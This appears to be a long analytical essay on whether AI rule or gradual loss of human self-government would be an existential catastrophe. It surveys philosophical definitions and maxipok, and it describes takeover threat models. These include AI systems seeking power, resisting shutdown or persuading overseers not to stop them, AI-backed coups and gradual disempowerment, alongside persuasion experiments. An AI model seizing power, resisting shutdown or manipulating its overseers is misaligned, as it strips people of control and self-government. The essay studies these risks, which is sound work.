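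In ordinary language, the word "existential" suggests that something's existence is at stake, and people under AI rule would still exist. The statement on AI risk that many researchers and company heads signed in 2023 likewise mentioned only extinction. Greaves concedes that many of the cases she wants to include are not obviously about the existence of anything, and says that ideally one would choose a different term for the broader idea. She keeps the word for continuity with earlier writing, and suggests that one could also read it as referring to the existence of a flourishing future.

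Her objections to the narrow definition remain: extinction comes eventually in any case, and some outcomes that people survive seem about as bad. Besides permanent tyranny, she mentions extreme climate change that permanently reduces the number of people the Earth can support but does not bring extinction any closer. If "existential catastrophe" means only extinction, analysts who worry about such outcomes will need another term for them.

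The argument from extinction is therefore a better reason to define the term narrowly than to rank permanent AI rule below extinction. Someone could accept the narrow definition, call permanent AI rule a "terminal political catastrophe", and still consider it as bad as extinction. To conclude that it is less bad, they would need a further argument about value, and Parfit's comparison doesn't provide one for permanent losses.

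### Whose ideal of the future?

Another reason to prefer a narrow definition is distrust of the people who would apply a broad one. In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2021) argue that existing ways of studying existential risk are not yet fit for purpose and may even increase harm. They mainly criticise what they call the "techno-utopian approach", which defines existential risk by the loss of very large amounts of value.

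Cremer and Kemp say this approach dominates the field and rests on three sets of ethical assumptions: utilitarian ones about maximising welfare, transhumanist ones about using technology to exceed present human limits, and longtermist ones about the importance of the far future. They say most people do not share these values, which is awkward for a field that often speaks of humanity as a whole. They also consider the approach undemocratic because it suits the interests of elites who are adding to existential risk.

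Bostrom's category of "permanent stagnation" shows how a definition based on "potential" can build in such an ideal. If humanity lived contentedly for a million years but chose never to develop advanced technology, Bostrom would classify its failure to reach technological maturity as an existential catastrophe. These people might think they had done very well. Someone who measured potential in the same way might also approve of an AI ruler that brought humanity to technological maturity quickly, whatever people had wanted.

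Cremer and Kemp propose separating the ethical questions from the analysis of human extinction and global catastrophe. They call the ethics of extinction "extinction ethics" and the ethics of different forms of society "existential ethics". Benevolent AI rule would belong mostly to existential ethics. Researchers could then estimate the chance of extinction without first deciding how much it matters who governs.

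One reply is that a definition based on value need not be utilitarian. Cotton-Barratt and Ord use "value" to mean whatever people care about, so a republican could adopt their definition and give self-government a very large weight. This answers the objection in theory, but somebody must still choose the weights, and Cremer and Kemp object largely to who has been choosing them.

But Cremer and Kemp's argument gives little support to ranking the loss of self-government below extinction. If the public ought to decide which futures to avoid, it might decide that permanent subjection to a machine is as bad as extinction. Their concern for democracy could even lead someone to treat the end of self-government as the worse outcome, because nobody could then debate which futures to avoid and act on the result.

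### Maxipok

The argument from degree, which does not depend on the meaning of a word, starts from a rule of thumb that Bostrom calls "maxipok". The rule is to maximise the probability of an OK outcome, meaning one that avoids existential catastrophe. Bostrom offers it to people who are trying to do good from an impartial point of view.

Under maxipok, a future is either OK or an existential catastrophe. Unless benevolent AI rule is an existential catastrophe, the rule ranks it equal to a world where people govern themselves well. Anyone who uses maxipok and cares about self-government must therefore either call its loss existential or give that loss no weight, except where it makes some other existential catastrophe more likely.

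In *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), the philosopher William MacAskill and Guive Assadi argue that people should not be forced to make this choice. In their example, advanced bioweapons allow small terrorist groups to kill everyone on Earth. A strong world government would reduce the risk of extinction this century from 1 per cent to 0. But it would also lock in more authoritarian control and reduce cultural and moral diversity, making the future 5 per cent less valuable at every later date.

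If the future without the world government is worth 100 and extinction is worth 0, the expected value is 0.99 × 100 = 99 without the government and 95 with it. Under maxipok, the government is still preferable because it makes an OK outcome more likely. It would have the higher expected value only if the risk it removed were above 5 per cent.

MacAskill and Assadi divide the effect of an action into two parts. In plain notation, with an existential catastrophe worth 0,

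change in expected value = (P₁ − P₀) × K₀ + P₁ × (K₁ − K₀)

P₀ is the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe without the action, and P₁ is the chance with it. K₀ and K₁ are the average values of the future in each case, assuming humanity avoids catastrophe. The first part of the sum is the action's existential impact, and the second is its trajectory impact. For the world government, the existential impact is (1 − 0.99) × 100 = +1 and the trajectory impact is 1 × (95 − 100) = −5, so the total is −4. Under Maxipok, only the +1 counts.

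A loss of self-government can be far more serious than this and still not be existential. If benevolent AI rule were worth 70 on the same scale, the future would lose 30 per cent of its value, too little to count as existential at an alpha of 0.5. Yet moving ten percentage points of probability from that outcome to a future worth 100 would add 3 to the expected value, while moving two points from extinction to the same future would add 2. Someone deciding how to spend money or political effort might therefore have good reason to work on protecting self-government first.

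### Dichotomy and its defenders

Maxipok would still be a good guide if almost every future were either close to worthless or close to some very high value. MacAskill and Assadi call this assumption Dichotomy. Their precise version adds that nothing people do now can move the future to somewhere between the two clusters. If that is right, improving an already good future can make little difference, and the priority is to avoid the bad cluster. Bostrom himself wrote that the concept of existential risk is most useful when likely scenarios divide fairly sharply into very good and very bad ones, and less useful when they vary continuously.

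One defence of Dichotomy is that decent civilisations tend to improve until they are nearly ideal. A society that achieved 1 per cent of the possible value might be good enough to eventually reach 90 per cent. MacAskill and Assadi reply with the example of an immortal dictator who holds all the power. The dictator might discover what is good and not care, or refuse to listen to moral arguments for fear of being persuaded. An AI ruler with fixed aims could behave the same way.

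A more economic version of this defence is that once people have all they want for themselves, they might spend the rest on doing good, so most resources in a very rich future would go to good ends. The authors point out that some selfish wants have no natural limit, such as wanting to live as long as possible or to own more than everyone else. People who spend on moral causes can also choose the wrong ones, such as filling the galaxy with temples to their god.

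Another defence of maxipok is that value has an upper limit that most surviving civilisations would come close to. On this view, a peaceful and prosperous world under AI rule might already be nearly as good as possible. But badness does not seem to have a limit, since a world of tortured beings apparently gets worse as more are added. Futures could then range from slightly bad to unimaginably bad, with no reason to expect them to fall into two clusters. MacAskill and Assadi add that humanity could reach roughly 10²² star systems. If a pleasant society on one planet is close to the best possible, even a tiny chance that someone fills all those systems with suffering could make humanity's survival bad in expectation, and the defence would then fail to support maxipok.

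The remaining defence is that the best use of resources may be so much better than any other that all futures without it are nearly worthless by comparison. If pleasure is what matters, for example, some arrangement of matter might produce a thousand times more of it per unit of energy than ordinary happy lives do. MacAskill and Assadi find the evidence mixed and remain agnostic. In one survey, over half of respondents rated their most intense experience at least twice as intense as their second most intense, which suggests that the best experiences may be far better than the rest. But the perceived strength of light, sound and weight grows much more slowly than the physical stimulus, and the same may be true of pleasure. None of this evidence concerns self-government, and someone who thinks freedom is part of a good future would learn little about its value from studies of intense pleasure.

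### Divided resources and uncertainty

MacAskill and Assadi also give two general arguments against Dichotomy that they think hold even if the best use of resources is vastly better than the others. The first is that different groups may divide the future's resources between them. Some groups might use their share extremely well and others badly, so the total value could fall anywhere between the extremes.

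Similarly, self-government could survive in part, as it does on Earth in Bales's galaxy of AI systems. Suppose self-governing human societies controlled 40 per cent of all the resources in use. If the AI systems' share were worth nothing, a future that could have been worth 100 would be worth 40, and each further percentage point under human control would add 1.

A division among thousands of groups could plausibly make the total value more predictable if the groups' values vary at random, because good and bad territories would average out. Most such futures would then be about equally valuable, and the main task would be to survive until the division took place. This objection is weaker if a few states or companies decide who gets what, since their political systems could then influence nearly every territory.

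The second argument is that nobody knows whether societies converge, whether value has a limit or how good the best use of resources is. Someone who gives some credence to possible futures falling into two sharp clusters, and some to their forming a smooth range, should average the two views and so put a good deal of probability on the middle.

MacAskill and Assadi admit that this is too quick. If the best futures would be enormously better in a world where Dichotomy is true, that possibility could dominate the calculation even if it is unlikely. But the same reasoning also supports considering more extreme claims. Suppose someone takes seriously the idea that the best use of resources is a thousand times better than typical uses, simply because so much would be at stake if it were true. Then they should also consider figures of a hundred thousand or ten billion. Unless they find each larger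 figure much less credible than the last, the most extreme one will always dominate. MacAskill and Assadi take this as a sign that something is wrong with the method of comparison. That seems reasonable, although there is no agreed method to replace it.

### Early choices that persist

Someone could reject Dichotomy and still defend a focus on the worst outcomes by arguing that the effects of everything else fade. Wars end, dictators die, and after ten thousand years it may hardly matter who won an election this century. If only extinction has lasting effects, nothing else matters much for the very long term.

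MacAskill and Assadi reply that this would not support maxipok, because existential risk includes more than extinction. It would support only the narrower rule of maximising the chance that human-originating civilisation survives. Anyone following that rule would have little reason to work on AI alignment, since AI systems that killed every human could carry on a civilisation that humans had started. This result is awkward for people who want an extinction-only definition because they worry about AI. They can avoid it by insisting that *human* survival is what counts, but then they need a reason for caring specifically about humans.

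The authors also doubt that the effects of everything except extinction fade with time. They think a lock-in of values, institutions or power this century is at least as likely as extinction, mainly because advanced AI could enforce a set of rules indefinitely. Earlier events could then have lasting effects by influencing who holds power when such enforcement becomes possible. A dictator might first secure power for ten years, use that time to secure twenty more, and develop the necessary AI within those twenty. Whether today's most powerful countries stay democratic could therefore matter for as long as civilisation lasts, and so could the design of the first global government and the legal status of digital beings.

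They propose that people who care about the long term should work on "grand challenges", events where the surrounding decisions could change the expected value of the future by at least 0.1 per cent. That threshold is 500 times lower than an alpha of 0.5. A permanent political settlement that made the future 5 per cent worse would easily pass it but fall far short of an existential catastrophe. A shorter version of the paper, Forethought's *Against Maxipok*, adds that none of this makes reducing existential risk less valuable in absolute terms.

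MacAskill and Assadi count some outcomes that humans survive as existential catastrophes, such as one in which a misaligned superintelligence creates a future of almost no value but keeps some humans alive, as people have kept giant pandas. On their view, benevolent AI rule and nominal self-government could be enormous losses without being existential catastrophes.

### Cotton-Barratt's reply

Cotton-Barratt, in *All of Owen Cotton-Barratt's Comments + Replies*, a page of his contributions to the Effective Altruism Forum, raises two main objections. One is that maxipok is a heuristic, so it cannot be true or false, and the way to test it is to compare how often it gives good answers with how often other rules that people might realistically follow do. A single case in which it fails, like the strong world government, does not show that people would do better with a different rule. He notes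 that MacAskill and Assadi suggest other aims but do not directly argue that pursuing them would work better.

This is a fair criticism of the case for replacing maxipok. It is a weaker defense of maxipok as a way of thinking about self-government, since anyone considering a permanent transfer of power to an AI system can ask how much value would be lost without using a rule of thumb.

Cotton-Barratt's other objection bears directly on whether the loss would be existential. He finds the strict form of Dichotomy implausible and doubts that Bostrom held it, but he has much more sympathy for a weaker claim. He suggests that most lock-ins that have predictable long-term effects and move humanity away from the best outcomes would leave a world less than 10 per cent as good as one without any of them. These would then be existential catastrophes in their own right, even at an alpha of 0.9.

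If he is right, the world-government example is misleading. A government that locked in authoritarian control would probably reduce the future's value by over 90 per cent, not 5 per cent. Someone using maxipok would then reject that government, because it would itself be an existential catastrophe and the alternative has a 99 per cent chance of avoiding one. The same would apply to many forms of AI rule that people might regard as tolerable.

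Cotton-Barratt presents this as an intuition and does not argue for it at length. He stresses the word "most" and accepts exceptions, such as an even division of the universe between a civilisation that will use its half well and one that will not.

### How much better an open future would be

Cotton-Barratt's disagreement with MacAskill and Assadi is ultimately about how much a future with a given lock-in is worth relative to one where people can still change course. The table shows how much expected value a lock-in would remove, on a scale where the best feasible future is worth 100 and extinction 0. For simplicity, it leaves out any effect on extinction risk.

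| Value if people can still change course | Loss if the lock-in is worth 4 | Loss if the lock-in is worth 30 |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | 95 per cent | 62.5 per cent |
| 50 | 92 per cent | 40 per cent |
| 10 | 60 per cent | None: the lock-in is better |

Cotton-Barratt's claim therefore requires both a low value for the lock-in and an open future that goes well. MacAskill's estimate counts against the claim, because he puts the value of a future in which humanity survives at only 5 to 10 per cent of the best feasible value. If open futures were worth 8 per cent on average, a lock-in would have to be worth less than 0.8 per cent to destroy over 90 per cent of the value. However, MacAskill's average includes futures that go wrong through lock-in, so futures that stay open may do considerably better than 8 per cent.

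History offers some evidence on whether people who can change course tend to improve. Most countries practised slavery in some form for centuries, and every country has now made it illegal. But that is a short record for predicting the next million years, and factory farming has grown enormously during the same period. There is no record of a civilisation that permanently lost the power to change course.

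The value of the lock-in depends more on ethics than on evidence. *No Easy Eutopia* gives reasons to think that one serious flaw could remove most of a future's value, in which case benevolent AI rule might be worth very little even if everyone under it was happy. Common sense is less demanding, and MacAskill and Assadi report their intuition that nobody should give up a guaranteed world of free and happy people for a 0.1 per cent chance of something better and a 99.9 per cent chance of painless extinction. Taken literally, that intuition implies only that the guaranteed world is worth more than a thousandth of the best one, which is compatible with Cotton-Barratt's claim.

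A more relevant gamble would replace guaranteed benevolent AI rule with a 10 per cent chance of an excellent self-governing future and a 90 per cent chance of painless extinction. If someone would refuse it because of how they value the outcomes, rather than because they don't want to die, they should deny that benevolent AI rule is an existential catastrophe at an alpha of 0.9. At an alpha of 0.5, the gamble has even odds, and far more people might hesitate.

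## Whether superintelligence would end human self-government

A superintelligence could exist without ruling anyone, just as a country can have a powerful army that stays out of politics. People could lose self-government to AI in three main ways. AI systems could seize power, which would probably lead to hostile AI rule. A few people could use AI systems to seize power and set up an AI-backed dictatorship. Or humans could gradually lose influence without anyone seizing power, through many separate decisions to let AI systems do the work, until only nominal self-government was left.

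### AI systems that take power

Bales follows Carlsmith in using "power" for whatever helps many kinds of agent pursue many kinds of goal, such as money, land or useful technology. He then summarises an argument, drawn mainly from Bostrom and Carlsmith, for expecting AI systems to seek power and get it:

1. AI systems keep improving, perhaps faster and faster, as they help with AI research and as their profits pay for more of it.
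2. They spread through the economy and the armed forces and may come to outnumber people.
3. Some of them pursue goals, either because designers want systems they can point at a goal or because the tendency emerges in training.
4. Power helps with almost any goal, and more power usually helps more, so many of these systems try to get a great deal of it.
5. Nobody yet knows how to make sure that their goals include respect for human flourishing.
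6. The systems are capable and numerous, and people have already handed them a lot of power, so the attempt may succeed.

Bales considers this argument far from decisive, and spends most of his paper on what would follow if it were right. He shows that assuming humans lose power whenever AI systems gain it confuses two kinds of power. Step 4 is about the ability to do things, which one party can gain without anyone else losing it. A researcher who cures cancer may become rich, but the patients gain too. Power *over* others, however, requires someone to be subject to it. The argument therefore needs a further step to show that powerful AI systems would leave humans powerless.

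Bales suggests that an AI system might want power over people so that it could make them work for its goals or stop them from switching it off. It might instead take the resources that people need.

In both cases, much depends on how broad the system's goals are. A system that only has to give advice on one stock trade within the next minute has no reason to control a country. A system whose goal is to make as much money as possible, by any method and with no time limit, might treat even minor human interference as a threat. Bales thinks it is an open empirical question whether AI systems will have such broad goals.

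To have a reason to control people, an AI system would also need abilities within what Bales calls a "Goldilocks zone". A weak system could not control anyone, while an extremely strong one would have little to gain from human labour and little to fear from human anger. If AI improves gradually, some systems will probably pass through this zone. But the zone may not exist, because any system able to control humanity might already be too capable to need to. A system that wants resources does not have to be in the zone, since it may want the land people live on even if it has no use for the people.

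Even within the zone, trade might serve a system better than force, because war harms the winner too. People would fight back with whatever AI systems they still controlled, and if several powerful systems were competing, people could side with some against the others.

Bales concludes that the case for radical disempowerment is fairly strong if one accepts extremely strong claims about AI. He lists ten relevant claims, including that some systems will have broad goals, that humans will be unable to control those goals well enough, and that force will work better than cooperation. He considers the existing arguments for such claims speculative. He guesses that AI systems will not seek power insatiably, partly because he expects people to act to reduce the risk. He gives no probabilities. He says the ten claims need not all be true for radical disempowerment to happen, so multiplying guesses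 for all of them would probably give too low a figure.

This is less reassuring for anyone who agrees with Sparrow that even an unused power over people makes them unfree. Bales thinks there is a strong case that AI systems would have such power if they were capable, ran crucial parts of the economy and the armed forces, and used that position to gain wealth, technology and political power. This would hold whether or not they needed human labour, and whether or not force worked better than trade. So people who think any unchecked power ends self-government should consider its loss more likely than people who think only active oppression does.

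### A few people with AI systems behind them

A seizure of power by humans requires less of the technology, because the AI systems would only have to follow orders and would not need goals of their own.

The people a ruler depends on can refuse to cooperate. As Kulveit and colleagues point out, even totalitarian states need humans to staff their security services, and this limits what a government can do. If it mistreats its soldiers and police, or the groups they come from, they may overthrow it or stand aside while others do. They may also refuse particular orders. In August 1991, hardliners failed to take control of the Soviet Union, partly because troops would not attack the Russian parliament building.

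The fewer people a plot needs, the fewer can stop it by refusing to take part. For example, if a plot succeeds only when ten military units all obey, and each independently has an 80 per cent chance of obeying, the chance that all ten obey is about 11 per cent (0.8 to the tenth power). If AI systems that always obey replace eight of the units, the chance rises to 64 per cent. These figures are only an illustration, because real units watch what the others do and a real plot might survive a few refusals.

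After a takeover, a dictator also currently needs many willing people to find opponents, keep officials loyal and keep the economy running. AI systems could monitor the population, predict protests and break them up before they grew. Kulveit and colleagues add that AI officials, if their makers could control them, would not build up their own followings, take bribes or challenge authority out of personal conviction. Incorruptible officials would help an honest government, but their lack of conviction would also make them useful to a tyrant.

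Making AI systems obedient would help prevent them from seizing power, but it could make it easier for humans to do so. Much would depend on who could give the systems orders or change their instructions, and on whether anyone else would notice. The plotters might be a head of government, a group of generals or the managers of an AI company. They might not need superintelligence if less capable systems could already do most of the work of soldiers, police and administrators.

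Present evidence shows that some elected governments will misuse surveillance, but it does not show that anyone could rule without human help. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) cites a phone-hacking campaign against opposition politicians in Greece and the use of Pegasus spyware against civil society groups in Poland. Spyware gives a government far less power than an automated army would, and Polish voters removed the governing party in 2023.

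Governments could require military and police AI systems to refuse illegal orders, which would restore some of the protection that human soldiers provide. But this would work only if the plotters could not replace the systems or rewrite their instructions, and if someone outside the plot decided what counted as illegal. Courts, rival states and other companies with their own AI systems could also resist. These obstacles are weakest if one group gets far ahead in AI and can act before others know what it has.

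### Influence that drains away

People could also lose power without anyone trying to take it. According to Kulveit and colleagues, economies, states and cultures stay roughly in line with what people want both because people act deliberately, such as by voting, striking or boycotting a company, and because these systems need people in order to work at all. They think this need may matter more than deliberate action, and that it is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

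In the United States, consumer spending is about 70 per cent of the economy, and pay for work has stayed at around 60 per cent of national income for over a century. Companies make what people want because people have money, which most of them earn by working. If AI systems did the work, most income would no longer go to workers unless governments redistributed it. Companies that insisted on close human supervision would lose business to those that did not. People would also have less reason to learn skills that machines might soon have, which would make the machines even harder to do without. In a simplified model by Kulveit and colleagues, wages rise at first and then collapse before automation is complete, so good pay would not be a reliable sign that workers were safe.

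Kulveit and colleagues cite the historian Charles Tilly, who argued that states became more inclusive and responsive partly because they depended on their citizens' work, taxes and military service. A state that needed skilled workers and motivated soldiers had reason to build schools and extend political rights. "Rentier states", which live on income such as oil revenue, can more easily ignore their citizens and buy the loyalty of elites and the army. A state funded by taxes on AI companies might do the same. If AI systems also wrote and interpreted its laws, citizens might need an AI system to find out what the law required of them.

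The effect on culture is harder to measure. Ideas that badly harm the people who hold them have tended to die out with those people, but AI systems could keep spreading such ideas whatever happened to people. The paper cites a small early example, "Sydney", a volatile and sometimes hostile personality that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023 and did little harm. Users posted their conversations with it, journalists wrote about it, and this material entered the training data for later models. A few lines of prompting could then produce similar behaviour in other companies' models.

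Kulveit and colleagues argue that the influence these systems have on one another can work against the public as well as protect it. Governments can regulate companies and voters can control governments, but for decades the tobacco industry used its money to shape both government policy and public attitudes. Attempts to fix one system can also weaken another. If automation took people's wages, a government could tax AI companies and pay everyone an income. People could live on these payments, but they would depend on a government that no longer depended on their taxes. Similarly, a government that protected people from manipulative AI content would gain more control over what voters see.

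People could lose their influence even if every AI system did exactly what its user asked. Kulveit and colleagues therefore argue that aligning individual systems with their designers' intentions is not enough, and say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

The argument that superintelligence would end human self-government depends heavily on the claim that governments listen to people because governments need them. Norway is a partial counterexample, because it has remained a democracy while earning enormous sums from oil and gas. It was already a democracy when it found the oil, so perhaps dependence on citizens matters more for gaining political rights than for keeping them. Pensioners also fit the theory poorly, since politicians court them for their votes even though they do little paid work and no military service.

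On the other hand, Norway's police and soldiers are still Norwegians, and the officials who count pensioners' votes are still human. No state has yet been able to function with only a tiny fraction of its people, so there is no historical evidence on whether elections would still decide who governs in a state that could.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, also points out that they all assume uninterrupted progress in AI. If progress stalled with people doing a third of the work, for example, strikes and tax revolts would still matter. This objection is weaker once a superintelligence exists, because such a system could by definition outperform people at almost everything. Even then, people might keep some leverage for a while, because somebody would have to build the robots, factories and power stations needed to replace their physical work.

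### Slow damage and the missing date

Kasirzadeh distinguishes two hypotheses about how AI could cause an existential catastrophe. Under the decisive hypothesis, an abrupt, large-scale event causes human extinction or irreversible decline. Under the accumulative hypothesis, many smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until something triggers an irreversible collapse.

She illustrates the accumulative hypothesis with a thought experiment set in 2040. Fake videos and propaganda have made rational public debate nearly impossible. Automation has eliminated almost 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1 per cent of people control over 70 per cent of the world's wealth. An AI-driven cyberattack then cuts off electricity across three continents. Markets crash, riots spread, governments are too distracted by their own crises to cooperate, and regional conflicts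 grow into larger wars.

In this story, states become too weak to provide basic services such as electricity, whereas Kulveit and colleagues fear states so strong that they can ignore their citizens. People cannot govern themselves if their government has no need to listen to them, or if no institution can carry out their decisions. Preventing one failure may make the other more likely. For example, sweeping surveillance powers might stop the cyberattack but also make the government harder to resist.

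The accumulative hypothesis also complicates definitions of existential catastrophe. In a passage Kasirzadeh quotes, Ord says he understands a catastrophe as "a single decisive event" rather than a combination of events that is bad in total. Her story contains a dramatic event, the blackout, although most of its causes come earlier. A gradual loss of influence might contain no such event. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes gradual loss of control both as building up until a critical event triggers a catastrophe and as lacking a single defining event. Only the first of these patterns includes an event that could be dated as Ord's single decisive event.

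Greaves's definition, based on expected value, has a similar problem because it also depends on how much value a single event removes. If each decision to hand tasks to AI systems removed 5 per cent of the remaining expected value, more than half would be gone after 14 decisions and more than nine tenths after 45. But no single decision would come close to an alpha of 0.5.

One could count the whole series as one event, as historians do with the fall of Rome. The loss would then depend on when the series began and what people expected at the time. If the future is worth 100 with self-government and 10 without it, and people have good reason to think its loss is 95 per cent likely, the expected value is 0.05 × 100 + 0.95 × 10 = 14.5. When self-government disappears, the value falls from 14.5 to 10, a loss of 31 per cent. A slow disaster that everyone expected might therefore never count as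 an existential catastrophe, unless one measured the loss from a time before they expected it.

In a gradual loss of self-government, one decision might make the rest nearly inevitable. If a country irreversibly gave AI systems control of its army, most of the expected value could disappear at that moment, even if daily life stayed the same for decades. People applying Greaves's definition to a gradual loss should therefore look for the point when recovery became unlikely, which may come long before anyone feels powerless.

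### Whether AI can win arguments

Experiments with today's AI systems can show whether parts of these routes are becoming possible. Persuasion matters to all of them. AI systems could talk their human overseers out of stopping them, a would-be dictator could use AI to win support, and voters could come to rely on AI for most of what they believe about politics.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four preregistered experiments with 18,978 conversations. In the first experiment, people rated their agreement with one of ten British policy positions on a scale from 0 to 100. They then discussed the position by text with either an AI system or a human, typically for about 14 minutes, and rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

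The human persuaders ranged from ordinary online workers to 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the topics together, spent an average of about eight hours on paid preparation, and could win a bonus of up to £1,000. Compared with unrelated chats, the ordinary workers moved opinion by 4.7 points and the debaters by 8.3. The AI systems moved it by about 13 points, beating the debaters by 4.6. Among people who had initially opposed a position, 48 per cent supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to a human persuader, depending on the group.

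Forty-three of the debaters later spent eight hours with a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have said in their place. They still lost by 4.1 points. The debaters had averaged 54 words per reply and taken about 95 seconds to write them, while the AI had produced 294 words almost at once. The gap closed only when the researchers limited the AI to a length and speed close to the debaters' own. Its advantage therefore seems to come mainly from supplying more information more quickly.

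In another experiment, the AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations for Save the Children. This is useful evidence because giving money costs people something, unlike moving a slider on a screen.

The results show that AI systems can out-argue skilled humans by text, but not that they can make people vote a particular way. Participants were already in one-to-one conversations, whereas campaigns first have to get people's attention. Rival campaigns could also use AI, which would cancel out some of the effects. The researchers told the AI what to argue for, so the results aren't evidence about whether an AI system would pursue political aims of its own.

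Changing someone's mind does not necessarily reduce their freedom. A voter who learns relevant facts from an AI and changes her view may be governing herself better than before. On Pettit's account, misrepresenting her options would interfere with her choice, but giving her good arguments would not. The size of a change in opinion does not show whether people were misled or given good arguments. The most worrying case for self-government is a single group controlling the most persuasive systems when nobody else can answer them.

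### What people already hand over

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied how people use an AI system in ordinary life by analysing 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude, a chatbot made by Anthropic, where the two lead authors work. They used automated tools to protect users' privacy. Two of the paper's authors also worked on *Gradual Disempowerment*.

The researchers call a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that their beliefs about reality are wrong, their value judgements are not really their own, or their actions do not fit their values. The researchers usually cannot tell from a conversation what the user did afterwards, so the study mainly measures the potential for situational disempowerment.

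In one example, someone is deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An AI might wrongly tell them that the land is degraded scrub, pressure them into caring less about the forest, or write a public comment for them that misstates their view. If AI distorted many people's comments like this, a government could no longer use a public consultation to learn what the public thinks.

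Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, severe potential to distort someone's view of reality, appeared in fewer than one in a thousand conversations, or fewer than 1,500 in the whole sample. About one in 300 conversations showed signs that the user was severely vulnerable. Rates were higher in personal areas such as relationships and lifestyle. Some users asked the AI to write every word of their romantic messages over dozens of exchanges, and others called it "Master" and asked its permission for everyday decisions.

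Some users also came to actual harm. A few acted on conspiracy theories that the AI had endorsed, and others sent messages it had written and later regretted sending them because the words did not feel like their own.

Among conversations on which users had given feedback, moderate or severe disempowerment potential seemed to become more common between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues do not know why, though different users may have been giving feedback. Users also rated conversations with this potential more favourably than average. This matters for the gradual route, since people may not resist a loss of independence that they enjoy. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that the higher ratings may also reflect a real wish to defer to someone else.

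However, a person's situational empowerment is weak evidence of who governs. By the study's definition, even a prisoner can be empowered if he understands his situation and acts on his own values. People under benevolent AI rule could therefore score very well on this measure while having no political power. Conversely, a voter who lets an AI write her love letters can still help to remove a government. The study is evidence about personal dependence on AI, which would threaten self-government only if it spread to political judgement or to the people who run institutions.

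There are some signs that AI is being used in politics itself. Sharma and colleagues mention that members of the British House of Commons appear to use AI to help write speeches, and Hackenburg and colleagues mention that campaigns reportedly use it to hold text conversations with voters. In both cases, AI helps with political work, but humans keep the authority to decide. A member of parliament who reads out an AI-written speech still casts her own vote and can lose her seat.

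Authority would pass to an AI system if its decisions took effect without human approval, or if officials approved them automatically because they could no longer judge them or because refusing would do too much harm. The second case would be harder to detect, since officials would still sign every decision. Giving the system an official title would not transfer authority if a human minister remained responsible for its decisions and could overrule them.

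### The case for continued human control

Some experts dismiss the worry. Bales quotes the AI researcher Yann LeCun, who called the idea that AI threatens humanity's existence "preposterously ridiculous". But Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with LeCun, take the threat seriously, so expertise in building AI does not settle the question.

A more detailed reason for doubt is that inventing a capable system is different from putting it in charge. Before relying on a new system, organisations have to change their procedures, train staff, satisfy regulators and find out where it fails. In hospitals, courts and armies, mistakes can kill people or ruin their lives, and the law usually holds a human responsible. If AI spreads slowly through such institutions, people will have time to notice problems and keep control of the most important decisions.

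Kulveit and colleagues answer that competition will force people to give way, because those who resist handing work to AI will lose out to those who do not. This is plausible for companies, which can go bankrupt, but less so for governments, because a parliament that insists on making its own decisions slowly does not go out of business. Governments do face military competition, but rivals sometimes agree on limits. In November 2024, the American and Chinese presidents affirmed that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. The statement was not binding, and it is much easier to keep people in charge of one rare decision than of thousands made every day.

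People might also be able to control systems more capable than they are. They could limit a system's access to money and machines, divide authority among several people, and use other AI systems to check its work. Sparrow assumes that a superintelligence could defeat any such limit, but its ability to do so must depend partly on what people have connected it to. A system that can only answer questions from a few trained staff has far fewer ways to gain power than one that runs a country's banks and electricity grid, although it could still try to persuade the staff. But such a tightly limited system would also be much less useful, so its owners would always have a reason to relax the limits.

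Politicians, officials and managers also want to keep their own power, and may refuse to hand it to machines. This makes a seizure of power by AI less likely, but it does little to prevent an AI-backed dictatorship, because a president determined to stay in charge might willingly replace uncooperative officials with obedient AI systems.

AI could also strengthen self-government. A system that explains a 900-page bill in plain language, or helps someone without a lawyer challenge an official decision, gives citizens abilities that only well-funded groups have now. In the persuasion experiments, AI won arguments by supplying facts quickly, and the same ability could help voters question their governments. But if citizens relied on a few companies' systems for this help, those companies would gain influence over what citizens knew and which decisions they challenged.

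Slow adoption of AI is a stronger reason to doubt a sudden seizure of power than a gradual loss of influence, which would take time anyway. Extra time helps only if people notice that they are losing influence and want it back. Kulveit and colleagues therefore suggest tracking measures such as labour's share of the economy, the proportion of major corporate decisions made mostly by AI systems, and the amount of money AI systems spend without supervision. If labour's share in the United States fell from around 60 per cent to 30 and voters could still remove governments and get unpopular laws repealed, that would count against the theory that political influence depends on economic usefulness. If governments became less responsive as the share fell, the theory would look much stronger, though by then people might have less power to act on the finding.

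## Whether the loss could be permanent

People who lost their self-government to AI might later win it back. The worst tyrannies of the twentieth century killed tens of millions of people, but they ended, and many of their subjects' grandchildren now vote in free elections. On most definitions of existential catastrophe, a political loss qualifies only if it is likely to last for most of humanity's future. A regime that rules for a thousand years would take up 0.1 per cent of a million-year future, but half of the future if humanity was going to die out in two thousand years anyway.

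### Why tyrannies have ended

In "The Totalitarian Threat", a chapter of Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), the economist Bryan Caplan asks whether the short lives of totalitarian regimes were inherent or accidental. By totalitarian regimes he means governments like those of Stalin, Hitler and Mao, which used terror to remake human behaviour. Such regimes hardly count as a global catastrophic risk if they are bound to fall quickly, but if they fell through bad luck or bad judgement, a later regime could learn from their mistakes.

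Caplan thinks the totalitarian regimes of the twentieth century could have lasted much longer. Nazi Germany fell only because it lost a war, and Hitler's own generals had wanted a less aggressive policy. Caplan overstates his case when he says that Hitler faced no serious opposition at home. Army officers nearly killed Hitler in July 1944, although Germany was already losing the war by then. Stalin and Mao both ruled until they died.

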